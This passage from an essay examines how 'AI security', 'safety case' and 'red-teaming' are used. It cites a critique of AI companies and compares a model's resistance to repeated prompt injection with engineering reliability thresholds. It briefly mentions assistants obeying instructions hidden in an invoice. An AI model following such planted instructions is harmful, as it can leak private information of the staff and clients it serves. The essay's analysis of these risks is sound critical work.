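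### What happens to the words

In some policy debates, "AI security" has come to mean stopping foreign states from stealing models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Security practitioners have objected that this protects the laboratories and neglects weaknesses in the systems they sell. Theft is a danger because a thief could remove the safeguards. But the assistant could still follow instructions contained in an invoice even if nobody stole the provider's model. If the fields merged under this narrow meaning of security, the company's employees and clients would gain little.

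Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a related complaint about "safety" in their April 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing trusted engineering terms and loosening them. They say AI companies use "safety case" for vague claims about models in general, whereas in engineering it means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Red-teaming originally meant staging an attack to see whether an organisation could detect it and respond, but in AI it often just means prompting a model for harmful answers.

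Khlaaf and Myers West wrote mainly about military systems and dismissed concerns about what models might do autonomously as speculative. The break-ins of 2026 have seriously weakened that part of their argument. Their point about standards is stronger. The lowest of the four established safety levels they cite requires a protective function to work at least 90% of the time when needed. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 injection attempts in 87% of scenarios, which is below that threshold, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the safety level doesn't assume an attacker who keeps trying.

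They also object to AI companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept. At the fictional company, the provider and the employer would decide for the staff. Suppose each of the 400 assistants sends 20 messages a day, and one message in 10,000 reveals something private. The provider could advertise a success rate of 99.99%, which might impress the employer more than the staff, because it means about four disclosures every working week.
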